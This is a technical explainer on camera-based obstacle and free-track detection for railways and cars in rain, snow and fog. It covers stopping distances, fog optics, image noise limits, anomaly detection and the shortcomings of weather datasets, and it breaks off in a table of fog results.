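# Camera-based obstacle and free-track detection in rain, snow and fog

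## What does a camera have to establish before a vehicle may drive on?

Camera-based obstacle detection is the automatic search of video images for people, vehicles, animals or objects in or near a vehicle's path. Cars use it for emergency braking and automated driving, and railways want it to replace the driver's eyes. Railways rank automation by grade (GoA), from GoA 0, where the driver runs on sight with no technical help, to GoA 4, where the train runs with no staff on board. At GoA 2, a technical system accelerates and brakes while a driver still watches the line. From GoA 3 there is no driver, so something else has to watch the line. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of railway sensor recordings from Hamburg, cites an industry survey that rates this as the most challenging of the driver's tasks.

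Most systems that detect obstacles and free track rely mainly on cameras, because an image carries enough detail to tell a person from a post. A neural network, a program trained on example images, interprets the image. Rain, snow and fog scatter light on its way to the lens and make familiar objects look different, so the image is worse and the network interprets it less reliably.

### "There is an obstacle" and "the path is free"

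It is much harder to establish from camera images that the path is free than that there is an obstacle. To report an obstacle, a detector needs only one region of the image that looks enough like a person, a car or a cow. The claim that the path is free covers every kind of object, over every metre up to the point where the vehicle could stop, and it presupposes that any object there would have been visible in the image. An empty detector output is not enough to establish this, because the output is also empty when the network cannot recognise an object or when fog hides the track.

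The dangerous error is reporting that the way ahead is free when it is not, usually called a missed detection or false negative. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study of driverless freight trains, defines its top-level hazard as the system signalling "no obstacle" to the train's controller when an obstacle is present.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RailVQA*, ran a detector on a sequence in which a bicycle lay across the left rail. They had trained the detector on railway images, with extra labels for common obstacles such as pedestrians and vehicles, but it logged "No objects" for twenty frames in a row. The additional frames did not help because the network failed in the same way on each one. When the log stays empty, their software instructs a large multimodal model (a general-purpose AI model that takes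 in images and text) to ignore the log and search the images itself, and in this sequence the model found the bicycle.

One stress test is not enough to determine how often that would work. The fallback is also slow, and it would run most of the time because the log for a railway line is normally empty. The fastest video configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested produced about 17 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that rate, a hundred-token answer would take about six seconds, during which a train at 120 km/h travels almost 200 m.

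### Closed lines, open lines and level crossings

Railways have long had equipment that establishes whether a section of track is free of trains, but it normally does not detect a fallen tree or a person. An axle counter compares the number of axles that enter a section with the number that leave. A track circuit sends a small current along the rails of a section to a relay at the far end. When a train's axles connect the two rails, the relay loses its current and the signalling system treats the section as occupied. The section counts as free only if the current reaches the relay, so a broken wire also makes it count as occupied. An object detector can report no obstacles without any comparable evidence that the track is free.

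Driverless metro lines have run since the 1970s, mostly on separated routes where restricted access and platform doors allow the system to assume a clear track, according to Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. The Nuremberg U-Bahn, for instance, needs no on-board computer vision. Main lines, by contrast, have level crossings, open platforms and long unfenced stretches, and Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, considers fencing them economically unjustifiable. From European accident figures for 2021, he estimates that roughly 70% of fatal cases involve a collision with a person and roughly 24% a collision with a passenger car. Animals are also a hazard. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) justifies cheap trackside sensors by citing a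 collision in December 2025, when the Rajdhani Express killed seven elephants in Assam.

That system, NETRA, uses a motion sensor and an ultrasonic rangefinder to wake a camera beside the line. It classified 95% of 113 motion events correctly and gave no false alarms. Even if all 113 events had been harmless, the sample would be too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in forty events.

Fixed cameras are more common at level crossings, of which the European Union had about 96,000 in 2021. Yan and Bengtsson (2026) explain in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* that inductive loops, wire coils under the surface that respond to metal, already detect cars there in any weather but miss pedestrians. A fixed camera has an advantage over a camera on a train because its background stays the same, so software can compare the current view with a reference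 view of the empty crossing. The software still has to ignore things such as newspapers, cardboard boxes and falling snow, and a single camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle. On a moving train, the background changes from frame to frame, and the software has to find the track again each time.

### How far ahead the path must be free

A vehicle may drive on if the path is free at least as far as its stopping distance:

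d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the time between the obstacle's appearance and the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The table applies the formula to a train and a car with plausible values. It also shows how large a person 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide appears in the 4,112-pixel-wide image from the 12-megapixel camera in *OSDaR23*. The lens's horizontal field of view of 30 degrees is an assumption.

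| | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Deceleration | 0.7 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Reaction time | 2 s | 1 s |
| Distance before braking starts | 67 m | 28 m |
| Distance while braking | 794 m | 55 m |
| Stopping distance | about 860 m | about 83 m |
| Person's height in the image | 16 pixels | 162 pixels |
| Person's width in the image | 4 to 5 pixels | 46 pixels |

The person thus covers about 70 pixels in the train camera's image and about 7,500 in the car's. Faster computing helps little, since reacting one second sooner shortens the train's 860 m stopping distance by only 33 m. Narrowing the field of view to 10 degrees helps more, because it makes the same person 48 pixels tall at 860 m, but the track soon leaves the picture in a curve. Tagiew and colleagues therefore call for several narrow-angle cameras pointing in different directions. Lowering the speed helps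 most, since the same train stops in about 230 m at 60 km/h.

The factor of ten between train and car depends on the chosen values; Tagiew puts the general ratio of braking distances at about five. He also stresses that a train cannot swerve and can only sound its horn and brake. Late detection still has some value, as his example of a train at 130 km/h and a car stranded on the track shows. With a deceleration of 1 m/s² and no delay, the train stops in time if the system recognises the car at more than 652 m. If the system recognises it at 590 m, the same formula gives an impact speed of 40 km/h. The German standard he uses assumes that the car's driver dies in an impact above that speed. Recognition at 350 m, about the greatest distance at which the driver can hear the horn, leaves about eleven seconds to get out.

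### From the image to the decision

*AI-based Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Train Control using Image Recognition* (Tiedemann, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Kiel University, describes a simple but complete processing chain. A segmentation network assigns each pixel of a camera frame to a category, which marks the rails, and the software turns the marked area into a polygon. In parallel, an object detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises. The software then checks which boxes overlap the rail polygon or lie near it, and whether the objects are moving towards it.

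The result is a danger score for the train's controller. Each object receives points for closeness to the rails, closeness to the train, movement towards the track and, above all, overlap with it. The rails get their own score, which rises if the polygon has a gap or a dent nearer than a set threshold. The controller receives the highest score. An object that the detector misses can still raise the score if it hides part of the rail. The thresholds have to change with the train's speed because they depend on its braking distance.

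In one of Tiedemann's field tests on a 17 km line, vibration blurred the image and the system missed objects. The overall score was about 20, where a low score means that the track appears safe. Such a system needs a separate check that the image is good enough. Otherwise it can report a clear track because the image is too poor to show obstacles.

Overlap in the image also only roughly indicates overlap in space. Tagiew and colleagues define the relevant zone as a three-dimensional tube formed by the train's predicted path and its minimum clearance profile. A person on the platform is outside the tube and therefore not an obstacle, while a bicycle hanging from the overhead line, as has happened in reported cases, is inside it. To place the tube correctly, the system must know which way the switches ahead are set. In curves it must also estimate distance accurately, because a small error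 can move an object across the tube's boundary. A car's software must similarly mark the lane or drivable surface, but a car can change its planned path by steering. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that results from road traffic do not carry over directly to rail because rail systems must assign objects to tracks and work over longer distances.

### Objects that nobody put on the list

Object detectors learn from thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each person or car and named its class. A training program adjusts the network until its own boxes come close to the human ones. The network then looks only for those classes. The object-detection task in RAIL-BENCH has seven: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole, road vehicle, bicycle and person. *OSDaR23* has twenty, including animals and drag shoes (metal wedges that stop wagons), but none for rocks or fallen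 trees, although the paper names both as possible obstacles. A longer list would help, but no list can cover every possible obstacle, and photographs of real obstacles on tracks are scarce.

The alternative is anomaly detection, in which a network learns what normal track looks like and whatever does not fit counts as a possible obstacle. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) applied this to railways in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*. They trained a small network to label each pixel as "railway" or "background", using 26,810 crops of obstacle-free railway scenes as railway examples and about 1.3 million everyday pictures as background examples. The network classifies each pixel from a patch only 21 pixels wide. In use, the software also needs a map and the train's position to locate the track in the image. A cluster of pixels that should be track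 but look like background is treated as an anomaly.

For the test they built *FishyRails*, a dataset of 7,142 railway images into which they pasted cut-out objects, adjusting the edges, brightness and blur to match. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most objects and most of its detections are correct. The small network scored 0.863. DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network and the best of the existing methods they compared, scored 0.535. The difference seems to come from how much of the scene each network processes. DeepLabV3 had learned that the area between two rails is railway, so it labelled small objects there as railway too. The small network processes only a 21-pixel patch, which doesn't include that context.

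Brucker and colleagues also tried a version that generates an obstacle-free copy of each scene and looks for differences in meaning between the copy and the original. It did about equally well overall, but failed when an object covered too much of the image for the version to generate a usable copy.

The tests were limited because they used artificial obstacles, took the position of the track from hand-made annotations, and located objects with a method that assumed at most one per image. The small network also flagged sand between the rails as an anomaly because the training images contained none, and snow between the rails could well have the same effect. This points to a difference between the two designs in bad weather. A detector with a class list tends to miss objects when they become faint. An anomaly detector can miss them too, but it more typically raises false alarms when the track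 looks strange, and a false alarm at least stops the train.

In *A Universal Railway Obstacle Detection System Based on Optical-Flow Guided Semi-Supervised Segmentation*, Guo, Cao and colleagues likewise segment the track area instead of listing obstacles, and they tested with real objects. The network outlined rocks, cubes and parcels even though the training images contained none of them. The average overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 0.93 at 5 to 10 m to 0.73 at 50 to 70 m, where it was 0.58 for branches. Their test site extends only 70 m, less than a tenth of the train's stopping distance in the table. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey that also covers doors, rails and overhead lines, finds that the adoption of such methods in railway operation is still limited.

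### Errors, scores and unfamiliar images

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an obstacle where there is none. In many cases, a main-line train that makes an emergency stop for one cannot release the brake until it has stopped completely, which delays other trains and can damage the vehicle. Tagiew argues that false alarms must be much rarer than missed detections, because the track is almost always empty and there are therefore many more opportunities for a false alarm. At ten frames a second, a system makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If it reported an obstacle in one of every 10,000 empty frames and braked each time, it would stop the train three or four times an hour. Developers can require more evidence before an alarm counts, such as agreement over several frames, but each such requirement makes missed or late detections more likely.

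A detector gives each box it draws around a possible object a confidence value, and reports only the boxes above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off lets it find more objects but also leads to more mistakes. The usual score for detectors, average precision (AP), summarises this trade-off by combining the results over all cut-offs into one number from 0 to 100%. AP50 counts a box as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

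AP measures performance on single images, but a train approaches an obstacle over time, so the distance of the first reliable detection matters. Tagiew therefore proposes to plot the distance at which a system has detected a given share of obstacles against its number of false alarms per hour. AP also weights all listed objects of a class equally, whether they lie on the rails or beside them, and leaves out objects that are not on the list. A high AP is evidence that a system's obstacle reports are reliable, but only weak evidence that the path is free when it reports none.

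All these scores hold for images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network learned from and those it processes in use, and Bätz and colleagues measured the effect of one unrelated to weather. In an earlier version of their benchmark, a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored an AP50 of 45.4% for persons in railway scenes. Further training on railway images raised this to 58.7%, although COCO already contained many people. The score for bicycles fell from 6.9% to 4.4% after the same training.

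## What do fog, rain and snow do to the picture?

Fog's effect on an image is easier to calculate than that of rain or snow. Fog droplets measure only 1 to 10 micrometres, according to Garg and Nayar's *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*. A camera cannot show such small droplets individually, so one equation describes their combined effect.

### The fog equation

Droplets between an object and the camera scatter some of the object's light out of its path. A beam of strength F loses βF dx in a thin layer of thickness dx, where β, the extinction coefficient, expresses how dense the fog is. Adding up the layers over a distance d gives the transmission, the fraction of the light that still arrives:

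t = exp(−βd)

The same droplets also scatter daylight into the camera. This airlight is what makes fog look white. A layer of thickness ds at distance s sends Aβ ds towards the camera, and the fraction exp(−βs) of that gets through. The sum over all layers up to the object is A(1 − t), where A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it shows. A pixel with brightness J in clear air therefore has this brightness in fog:

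I = J·t + A(1 − t)

*DehazeNeRF* (2023) derives the equation the same way, assuming that the fog neither emits nor absorbs light, that light scatters only once, and that fog and lighting are uniform. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) also assumes that pixel values are proportional to the incoming light, which is true of raw sensor data but not of most finished photographs. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) points out that a constant A is generally realistic only by day. Researchers also use the equation to add fog to clear training images.

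Weather services do not report β but visibility. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines it as the distance over which the air weakens a parallel beam of lamplight to 5% of its strength. Setting t to 0.05 gives

V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

Fog is officially defined as visibility below 1 km, which means β is at least 0.003 per metre (*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 2026).

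The 5% is the contrast at which an observer can just recognise a large black object against the horizon. This is a convention, and researchers have proposed thresholds from 0.8% to 20%. WMO advises observers to choose objects at least half a degree across, because smaller ones disappear sooner. A standing person spans half a degree at 200 m, so a reported visibility of 500 m does not mean that anyone could see a person at that distance.

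### A worked example

Suppose that in clear air an object has a grey level of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the background directly behind it has 150. The airlight is 200. With a visibility of 200 m, t is 0.22 at a distance of 100 m. The object then appears at 50 × 0.22 + 200 × 0.78 = 167 and the background at 150 × 0.22 + 200 × 0.78 = 189. The airlight adds the same 156 levels to both, so it cancels out of the difference, which shrinks from 100 levels to 22. At 400 m both round to 200, so the object disappears from the 8-bit image.

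The table gives the remaining difference for other cases, including the stopping distances calculated earlier for a car at 100 km/h and a train at 120 km/h.

| Distance | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 500 m | Visibility 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 m (car stops) | 29 | 61 | 78 |
| 100 m | 22 | 55 | 74 |
| 200 m | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| 400 m | 0.25 | 9 | 30 |
| 860 m (train stops) | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 8 |

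In fog where the car's camera still works with reduced contrast, the train's camera therefore has no usable contrast at the distance that matters. The starting difference of 100 levels, 39% of the scale, is also generous. In *Resolution loss without imaging blur*, Treibitz and Schechner (2012) measured differences of 5 to 50% in well-exposed outdoor images, with about 10% for houses behind trees. If the object and background differ by only 25 levels in clear air, every entry in the table falls to a quarter of its value.

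### What a better camera can add

Software can subtract the airlight and stretch the remaining difference until it is easy to see. This would work at any distance if images had no noise or rounding, but real images contain noise, and fog adds more. The number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates at random, and the fluctuation grows with the total brightness. Treibitz and Schechner explain that subtracting the airlight removes its average brightness but not its fluctuation. Their calibration figures for one 8-bit camera imply noise of about 2 grey levels in a bright, foggy pixel.

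If σ is the noise and the difference has to be at least k times as large, the greatest usable distance is

d = (1/β) · ln(ΔJ / kσ)

where ΔJ is the difference in clear air. A value of 3 for k is reasonable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, photographed a black-and-white test chart in a fog chamber, and this value fitted the finest patterns that people could still make out. With a difference of 100 levels, a noise of 2 levels and a visibility of 200 m, the formula gives 188 m for a single pixel.

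Because of the logarithm, each halving of the noise adds the same distance, ln 2/β, which is 46 m at a visibility of 200 m and 231 m at 1,000 m. To extend the 188 m to the train's 860 m, engineers would have to reduce the noise by a factor of about 24,000. Where photon noise dominates, even one halving takes four times as much light.

Averaging a square of W × W pixels also reduces the noise to 1/W of that of a single pixel, but the square must not be larger than the object, or the background dilutes the object's signal. Large objects therefore stay visible longer than small ones. In a misty scene that Treibitz and Schechner examined, the windows of buildings 2 km away were no longer visible but the outlines were, and at 3.5 km the outlines had vanished too. Fog causes this loss of detail without blurring the image.

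The 12-megapixel train camera from the earlier example, with its assumed 30-degree lens, shows a person at 400 m as about 34 by 10 pixels. Averaging over all these pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 18. This extends the limit at 200 m visibility from 188 m to about 380 m, by the formula above. Averaging ten successive frames as well reduces the noise by a further factor of √10 and extends the limit to about 450 m, which is only half the train's stopping distance. These figures assume an evenly dark person, perfectly even fog and software that already knows which pixels to combine.

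Averaging more pictures extends the range less than it would if the noise were purely random. Chen and colleagues took 200 pictures of a chart 5 km away, one every 0.1 seconds. Averaging them increased the range by a factor of 1.2, or by 1.7 in units of 1/β. With purely random noise, the increase could have been ln √200, or about 2.65, in the same units. After about 100 frames the noise hardly fell any further, because the remaining noise did not vary at random. Taking the 200 pictures took 20 seconds, in which a train at 120 km/h covers about 670 m.

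Averaging frames can recover a difference smaller than one grey level only if the noise is large enough to push the pixel from one level to the next. Otherwise the pixel has the same rounded value in every frame. One of the two cameras in the fog chamber recorded only 8 bits, and the number of grey levels limited its range more than noise did. Contrast-enhancing software made objects visible to it through about 12% more fog, but helped less with small objects.

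### Headlights in fog

At night the vehicle's own lamps light the scene, so their light has to cross the fog twice. With a visibility of 200 m, 5% of the lamplight gets through the fog to an object 100 m away and back, compared with 22% for daylight travelling from the object to the camera. The beam also spreads out on the way, and the fog just in front of the vehicle, where the beam is strongest, scatters light straight back into the lens.

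Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, measured how the direction of the light affects a camera's view through fog. They pointed a camera at a black disc inside a white ring, filled the space between with artificial fog and moved a lamp around the target from 0 to 85 degrees off the camera's axis. At a visibility of about 2.4 m, the lamp at 0 degrees covered the image with a bright glow. At 45 degrees the target was visible but faint, and at 85 degrees there was little glow but also little light on the target. As the fog thinned, the contrast recovered soonest with the lamp at 30 to 65 degrees.

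Light travelled only 2.1 m through the fog chamber, but the fog was so dense that the light lost about as much as a headlight beam loses travelling to an object 90 m away and back at 200 m visibility. Images taken at the same visibility can differ considerably depending on where the lamps are. For a camera directly above the headlights, the visibility figure is too optimistic.

Light from a lamp that shines towards the camera crosses the fog only once, and a strong lamp can remain visible well beyond the reported visibility, though often with a halo. A camera may therefore show a signal but not an unlit obstacle closer to the camera.

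### Rain in the air

Raindrops are 0.1 to 10 mm across and fall at up to 10 m/s, according to *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). Distant drops are too small in the image to show individually and act like thin fog. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculate their transmission as

t = exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

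with the rainfall rate R in millimetres per hour and d in kilometres. For moderate rain of 10 mm/h this corresponds to a visibility of about 2 km, and for heavy rain of 50 mm/h to about 700 m. At the train's stopping distance of 860 m, the moderate rain lets through 28% of the light and the heavy rain 2.5%. These are rough values, as WMO warns that its visibility measure needs more care in rain and snow than in fog.

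Tremblay and colleagues calculate that only about 1% of raindrops cover a pixel or more in a typical car camera's image. These nearby drops fall far enough during the exposure to leave streaks. The streaks are usually bright, although the drops are transparent. Garg and Nayar showed that a drop works like a wide-angle lens and gathers light from almost half of its surroundings, including much of the sky, so the drop's brightness depends little on what is directly behind it.

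A falling raindrop hides very little of the scene. A drop 2 mm wide falling at 7 m/s crosses a given line of sight in about 0.3 ms, so it blocks about 3% of the light in a 10 ms exposure. A drop usually affects a pixel for only one frame, and the frames before and after show the same spot without it. A detection method from Columbia University uses this to find rain in video.

Longer exposures make the streaks fainter. Columbia University researchers varied the exposure from 8 to 125 ms and confirmed that the visibility of rain falls with the square root of the exposure time, so rain was about a quarter as visible at the longest setting as at the shortest. Garg and Nayar's *When Does a Camera See Rain?* concludes that suitable settings can reduce or even remove rain without changing how the scene looks. There is less freedom to choose such settings on a moving vehicle. During a 125 ms exposure,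 a pedestrian crossing the road 83 m ahead at 1.5 m/s would smear across about 17 pixels of the 12-megapixel image. An object straight ahead of a train moves much less in the image, but vibration blurs it, as it did in Tiedemann's field test.

Headlights make falling drops much more visible at night. *Light and Water Drops* notes that drops are hard to see without direct light but can become the brightest things in view under a lamp.

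### Drops on the glass, spray and wet surfaces

A drop on the lens or windscreen degrades the picture more than a falling drop because it stays in place. It bends light so strongly that the scene behind it appears upside down, as *Realistic real time rain rendering* mentions for windscreens. The camera focuses on the distance, so the drop appears as a large blurred patch. A drop 3 mm wide on a pane 10 cm in front of the train camera spans about 230 pixels, while a person at 860 m is 16 pixels tall. If the drop covers only part of the lens opening, a sharp but weaker image remains under the blur. If it covers the whole opening, fine detail in that patch is lost until the drop moves or a wiper removes it. In fog, condensation on the lens has a similar effect.

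Spray from the wheels of other vehicles acts as dense local fog and also leaves drops on the glass. In uneven fog, transmission depends on the total amount of water along the line of sight, not just on distance. Ten metres of spray with a local visibility of 10 m removes 95% of the light, as much as 200 m of fog with a visibility of 200 m. Weather reports do not cover this spray, which moves with the vehicle that causes it.

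Water darkens asphalt and ballast. Puddles and smooth wet roads show reflections of vehicles and lamps, which a detector can mistake for real objects. At night, a film of water on the road reflects much of the headlight beam forwards instead of back to the camera, so painted lane markings look faint.

### Falling snow and snow on the ground

Snowflakes are opaque and fall much more slowly than rain. At 1 m/s, a flake 5 mm wide takes 5 ms to cross a line of sight, so it blocks half of a 10 ms exposure, compared with 3% for the raindrop. Each flake affects only a few pixels or a small patch, but together the flakes cause a flicker that, according to *Spatio-Temporal Frequency Analysis for Removing Rain and Snow from Videos*, confuses vision algorithms. They also break up the edges of objects, which Yan and Bengtsson consider one reason heavy snow can make objects unrecognisable.

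The effect is worst for small, distant objects. A 5 mm flake 2 m from the train camera is 19 pixels wide and can cover the whole image of a person at 860 m. A later frame will usually show the person again, unless the snow is so dense that another flake has taken its place. Vehicle speed makes this harder, because nearby flakes move quickly outwards in the image from the point the vehicle is heading towards, but those close to that point, where straight track disappears into the distance, shift little from one frame to the next.

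Snow on the ground hides lane markings, sleepers and sometimes the rails, and it can bury a rock or a fallen branch completely. A partly covered object keeps some of its outline but loses its usual colour and texture. It also has less contrast with its surroundings, even before fog reduces that contrast further. If snow reduces the difference between an object and the track from 100 grey levels to 10, and fog limits visibility to 200 m, the greatest distance at which the object can be detected falls by ln 10/β, or 154 m. Snow and ice on the lens can block the view entirely.

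### Lost information and unfamiliar information

Training can help a network detect an obstacle only if the image still contains information about it. That information is lost if images with and without the obstacle differ only by random noise. The network's output depends only on the image, so it will then report an obstacle equally often in both cases. If it misses 1% of the obstacles, it also raises a false alarm on 99% of the empty tracks.

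Information is merely unfamiliar if the obstacle still changes the image measurably, but in a way that was rare or absent in training. At a visibility of 1,000 m, an object 400 m away differs from its background by 30 grey levels, far more than the noise. A detector trained in clear weather may miss it because it is pale and its edges are weak, and training on foggy images can help. At a visibility of 200 m, the same object differs by a quarter of a level. Averaging can recover some of that difference, so the boundary between unfamiliar and lost information is gradual. But for an object 860 m away at the same visibility, the difference is only 0.0003 levels, and the information is lost for practical purposes.

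Most kinds of bad weather cause both problems, in different proportions:

| Effect | Lost | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, distant rain | Objects with less contrast than the noise | Pale, grey objects at shorter distances |
| Headlight glow | Objects too faint to stand out from the noise in the glow | Halos and uneven brightness |
| Falling raindrops | Very little | Bright streaks |
| Drops on the glass | Detail finer than the blur | Distorted or partly blurred objects |
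| Spray | Whatever is behind dense spray | Moving white clouds |
| Wet surfaces | Markings that return too little light | Dark ground and mirror images |
| Falling flakes | Small objects in single frames | White spots and broken edges |
| Snow on the ground | Buried objects | White track and altered outlines |
| Ice or snow on the lens | Everything behind it | Nothing useful remains |

A person hidden behind a snowflake in one frame is visible in the next, so a network that processes several frames can recover information that a single-frame network cannot. Radar can also help, because its waves pass through fog that blocks visible light.

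Networks can also fill gaps in the picture using patterns learned in training. This works fairly well for snow-covered rails, because rails continue smoothly and a few visible metres or a map show where they run. It does not work for obstacles, because tracks are almost always empty and the network will therefore fill in a hidden stretch as empty, whether or not something is lying there.

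## How much worse do trained detectors get, and on what images is that measured?

Researchers usually measure how much bad weather worsens a detector's performance by comparing its score on a collection of clear images with its score on a different collection of bad-weather images. The difference therefore also reflects changes in streets, cameras and labelling methods. Ideally, they would photograph the same scene in clear air and in fog, with the same people and vehicles in the same places, but this is hardly possible outdoors.

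### Collections of road and rail images

Much of the evidence for cars comes from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a set of 4,006 images from Swiss roads, with about 1,000 each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The researchers kept only stretches with intense weather and allowed only one condition at a time, so the foggy images contain neither rain nor darkness. Annotators assigned each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. The seven earlier sets in the paper's comparison contain a total of only 174 pixel-labelled images of real fog.

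The Seeing Through Fog dataset (2020) combines recordings from northern Europe with tests in a fog chamber, and MUSES (2024) covers each type of weather by day and by night. K-Radar, a South Korean dataset, has about 35,000 frames. *DinoRADE* (2026), a study of combined radar and camera detection, estimates that weather partly or fully blocks the camera's view in some 17,000 of them. For *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026), Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian labelled 750 images by hand, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route, weather and light.

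Bätz and colleagues compare the public railway datasets by type of line and labelled objects, but their overview has no column for weather. A dash in the table marks datasets whose weather conditions they do not describe.

| Collection | Size | Real weather | Possible obstacles | Results by weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (rail) | 8,500 images | Varied | Few labelled | No common test |
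| OSDaR23 (rail) | 1,534 time steps | – | People, vehicles, animals; some staged | No common test |
| OSDaR26 (rail) | 15,646 time steps | – | Similar to OSDaR23 | No common test |
| RailGoerl24 (rail) | 12,205 images from one site | – | Staged people and bicycles | No common test |
| RAIL-BENCH (rail) | 2,500 images | Varied | People, road vehicles, bicycles | No |
| ACDC (road) | 4,006 images | Fog, rain, snow, night | Road users | Yes |
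| Seeing Through Fog (road) | About 12,000 frames, plus 1,500 from the chamber | Fog, rain, snow | Road users | Yes |
| MUSES (road) | 2,500 images | Fog, rain, snow, by day and night | Road users | Yes |
| K-Radar (road) | About 35,000 frames | Fog, rain, sleet, snow | Road users | Yes |
| Gohari and colleagues (road) | 750 labelled images | Fog, rain, snow | Road users | Yes |

The road datasets cover weather much better, but their obstacles are ordinary traffic. ACDC gives everything outside its 19 classes a fall-back label that is ignored in training and testing, so a detector could miss a rock on the road without lowering its score. *TWIST* (Ali, Stenger and colleagues, 2026) offers a rail dataset that does include bad weather, with about 38,000 images taken in rain, snow, fog and darkness, among other conditions. However, its labels mark trains rather than obstacles in front of them.

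Weather tags also don't reliably indicate the weather in an image or its severity. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows driving images tagged "rainy" that were taken on clear or cloudy days. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) notes that "rainy" images in BDD100K, a large American driving set, often show only a wet road. *DAWN* (2020) consists of 1,000 images found through Google and Bing searches for terms such as "foggy" and "sleet rain", which don't specify severity. Thin fog with 1,000 m visibility and dense fog with 200 m visibility would both count as "foggy".

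### Labelling what fog hides

An annotator working from a foggy image can label only what is visible in it. If fog hides a pedestrian 200 m away, the pedestrian gets no label, so missing them carries no penalty and detecting them counts as a false alarm. *DinoRADE* reports that some of the detector's apparent false alarms on K-Radar were real objects without a label. A test with such labels measures how well the detector finds what the annotator could see, and leaves out objects that neither could see.

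Sakaridis and colleagues reduced the problem by driving each route again in clear weather and using the GPS tracks to match every bad-weather image with a clear image from nearly the same spot. Annotators first labelled the bad-weather image alone, leaving out pixels they were unsure of. They then used the clear image and the video around the original frame to fill in what they could now identify and correct mistakes. The pixels whose label changed in this second round form a mask of "invalid" regions, where the bad-weather image alone had not been enough. Annotating one image took 3.3 hours on average.

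The clear view helps annotators label things that stay in place, such as kerbs, poles and rails, but it can't show a pedestrian who stood there on the foggy day. For people and vehicles, annotators depend on the video, in which an object may become recognisable as the camera gets closer. Using video should suit railways, because a train follows a fixed route and passes close to anything beside its track, but it fails when a person or animal leaves before the train arrives.

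Another option is to label the images using a different sensor. For *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026), experts first drew boxes around objects in point clouds from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software then projected the boxes into the camera images, and people checked the result. This way, an object too faint for the camera can still get a label. However, dense fog also weakens lidar, because it works with light.

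Many test sets also drop small objects. Gohari and colleagues labelled the objects they could identify, then removed boxes below 20 by 20 pixels from the evaluation so that small, ambiguous objects would not distort the scores. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but in the earlier train camera example, a person is less than 20 pixels wide beyond about 190 m. A railway test with this rule would exclude everyone in the remaining 670 m of the train's stopping distance.

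### Few images for each combination

A detector's miss rate depends on at least the type and severity of the weather, the distance and the kind of object. Three types of weather (fog, rain and snow), three severities, five distance bands and the seven RAIL-BENCH classes make 315 combinations, or 630 if each is also tested in darkness. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of the objects in one combination, testers need about 300 independent examples without a miss, which comes to almost 95,000 for all 315 combinations.

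Existing image sets contain far too few objects to measure detectors at each combination of weather severity and distance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report 238 people and 23 buses in the foggy ACDC images they used, and 22 trucks in the night images. Spread evenly over three severities and five distance bands, the foggy images would provide about 16 people and one or two buses per combination.

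Small samples also make scores erratic. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports results by class and condition on ACDC's validation set, which has about 100 images per condition. The night images contain no buses. One detector scored an AP of 65.6% for buses in fog and 1.5% in snow. For another class, four detectors all scored exactly 66.3% in fog, which would be unlikely if the class had more than a few examples there. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests that scarce samples may explain the uneven results for trains, motorcycles and bicycles.

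Large label counts from video can come from few different objects. The railway dataset by Diotallevi and colleagues has more than 7 million labels, 11,444 of them for animals, all from 88 minutes of recordings in Hamburg and Berlin, divided into 263 sequences. The same animal gets a new label in every frame and for every sensor, so the number of different animals must be far smaller than 11,444. Diotallevi and colleagues do not break the labels down by weather.

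### Early measurements

Michaelis and colleagues made the first widely used benchmarks for this problem in 2019 by damaging ordinary test images. They used 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each at five strengths, and tested detectors that had never trained on such images. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, kept 60% of its score on undamaged images for Pascal VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, and 33% for Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with many small objects.

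They also tested it on Cityscapes images with computed fog. The set gives the fog's density as an extinction coefficient, which the formula from the previous section converts into visibility:

| Visibility | AP | Share of the clear score |
|---|---|---|
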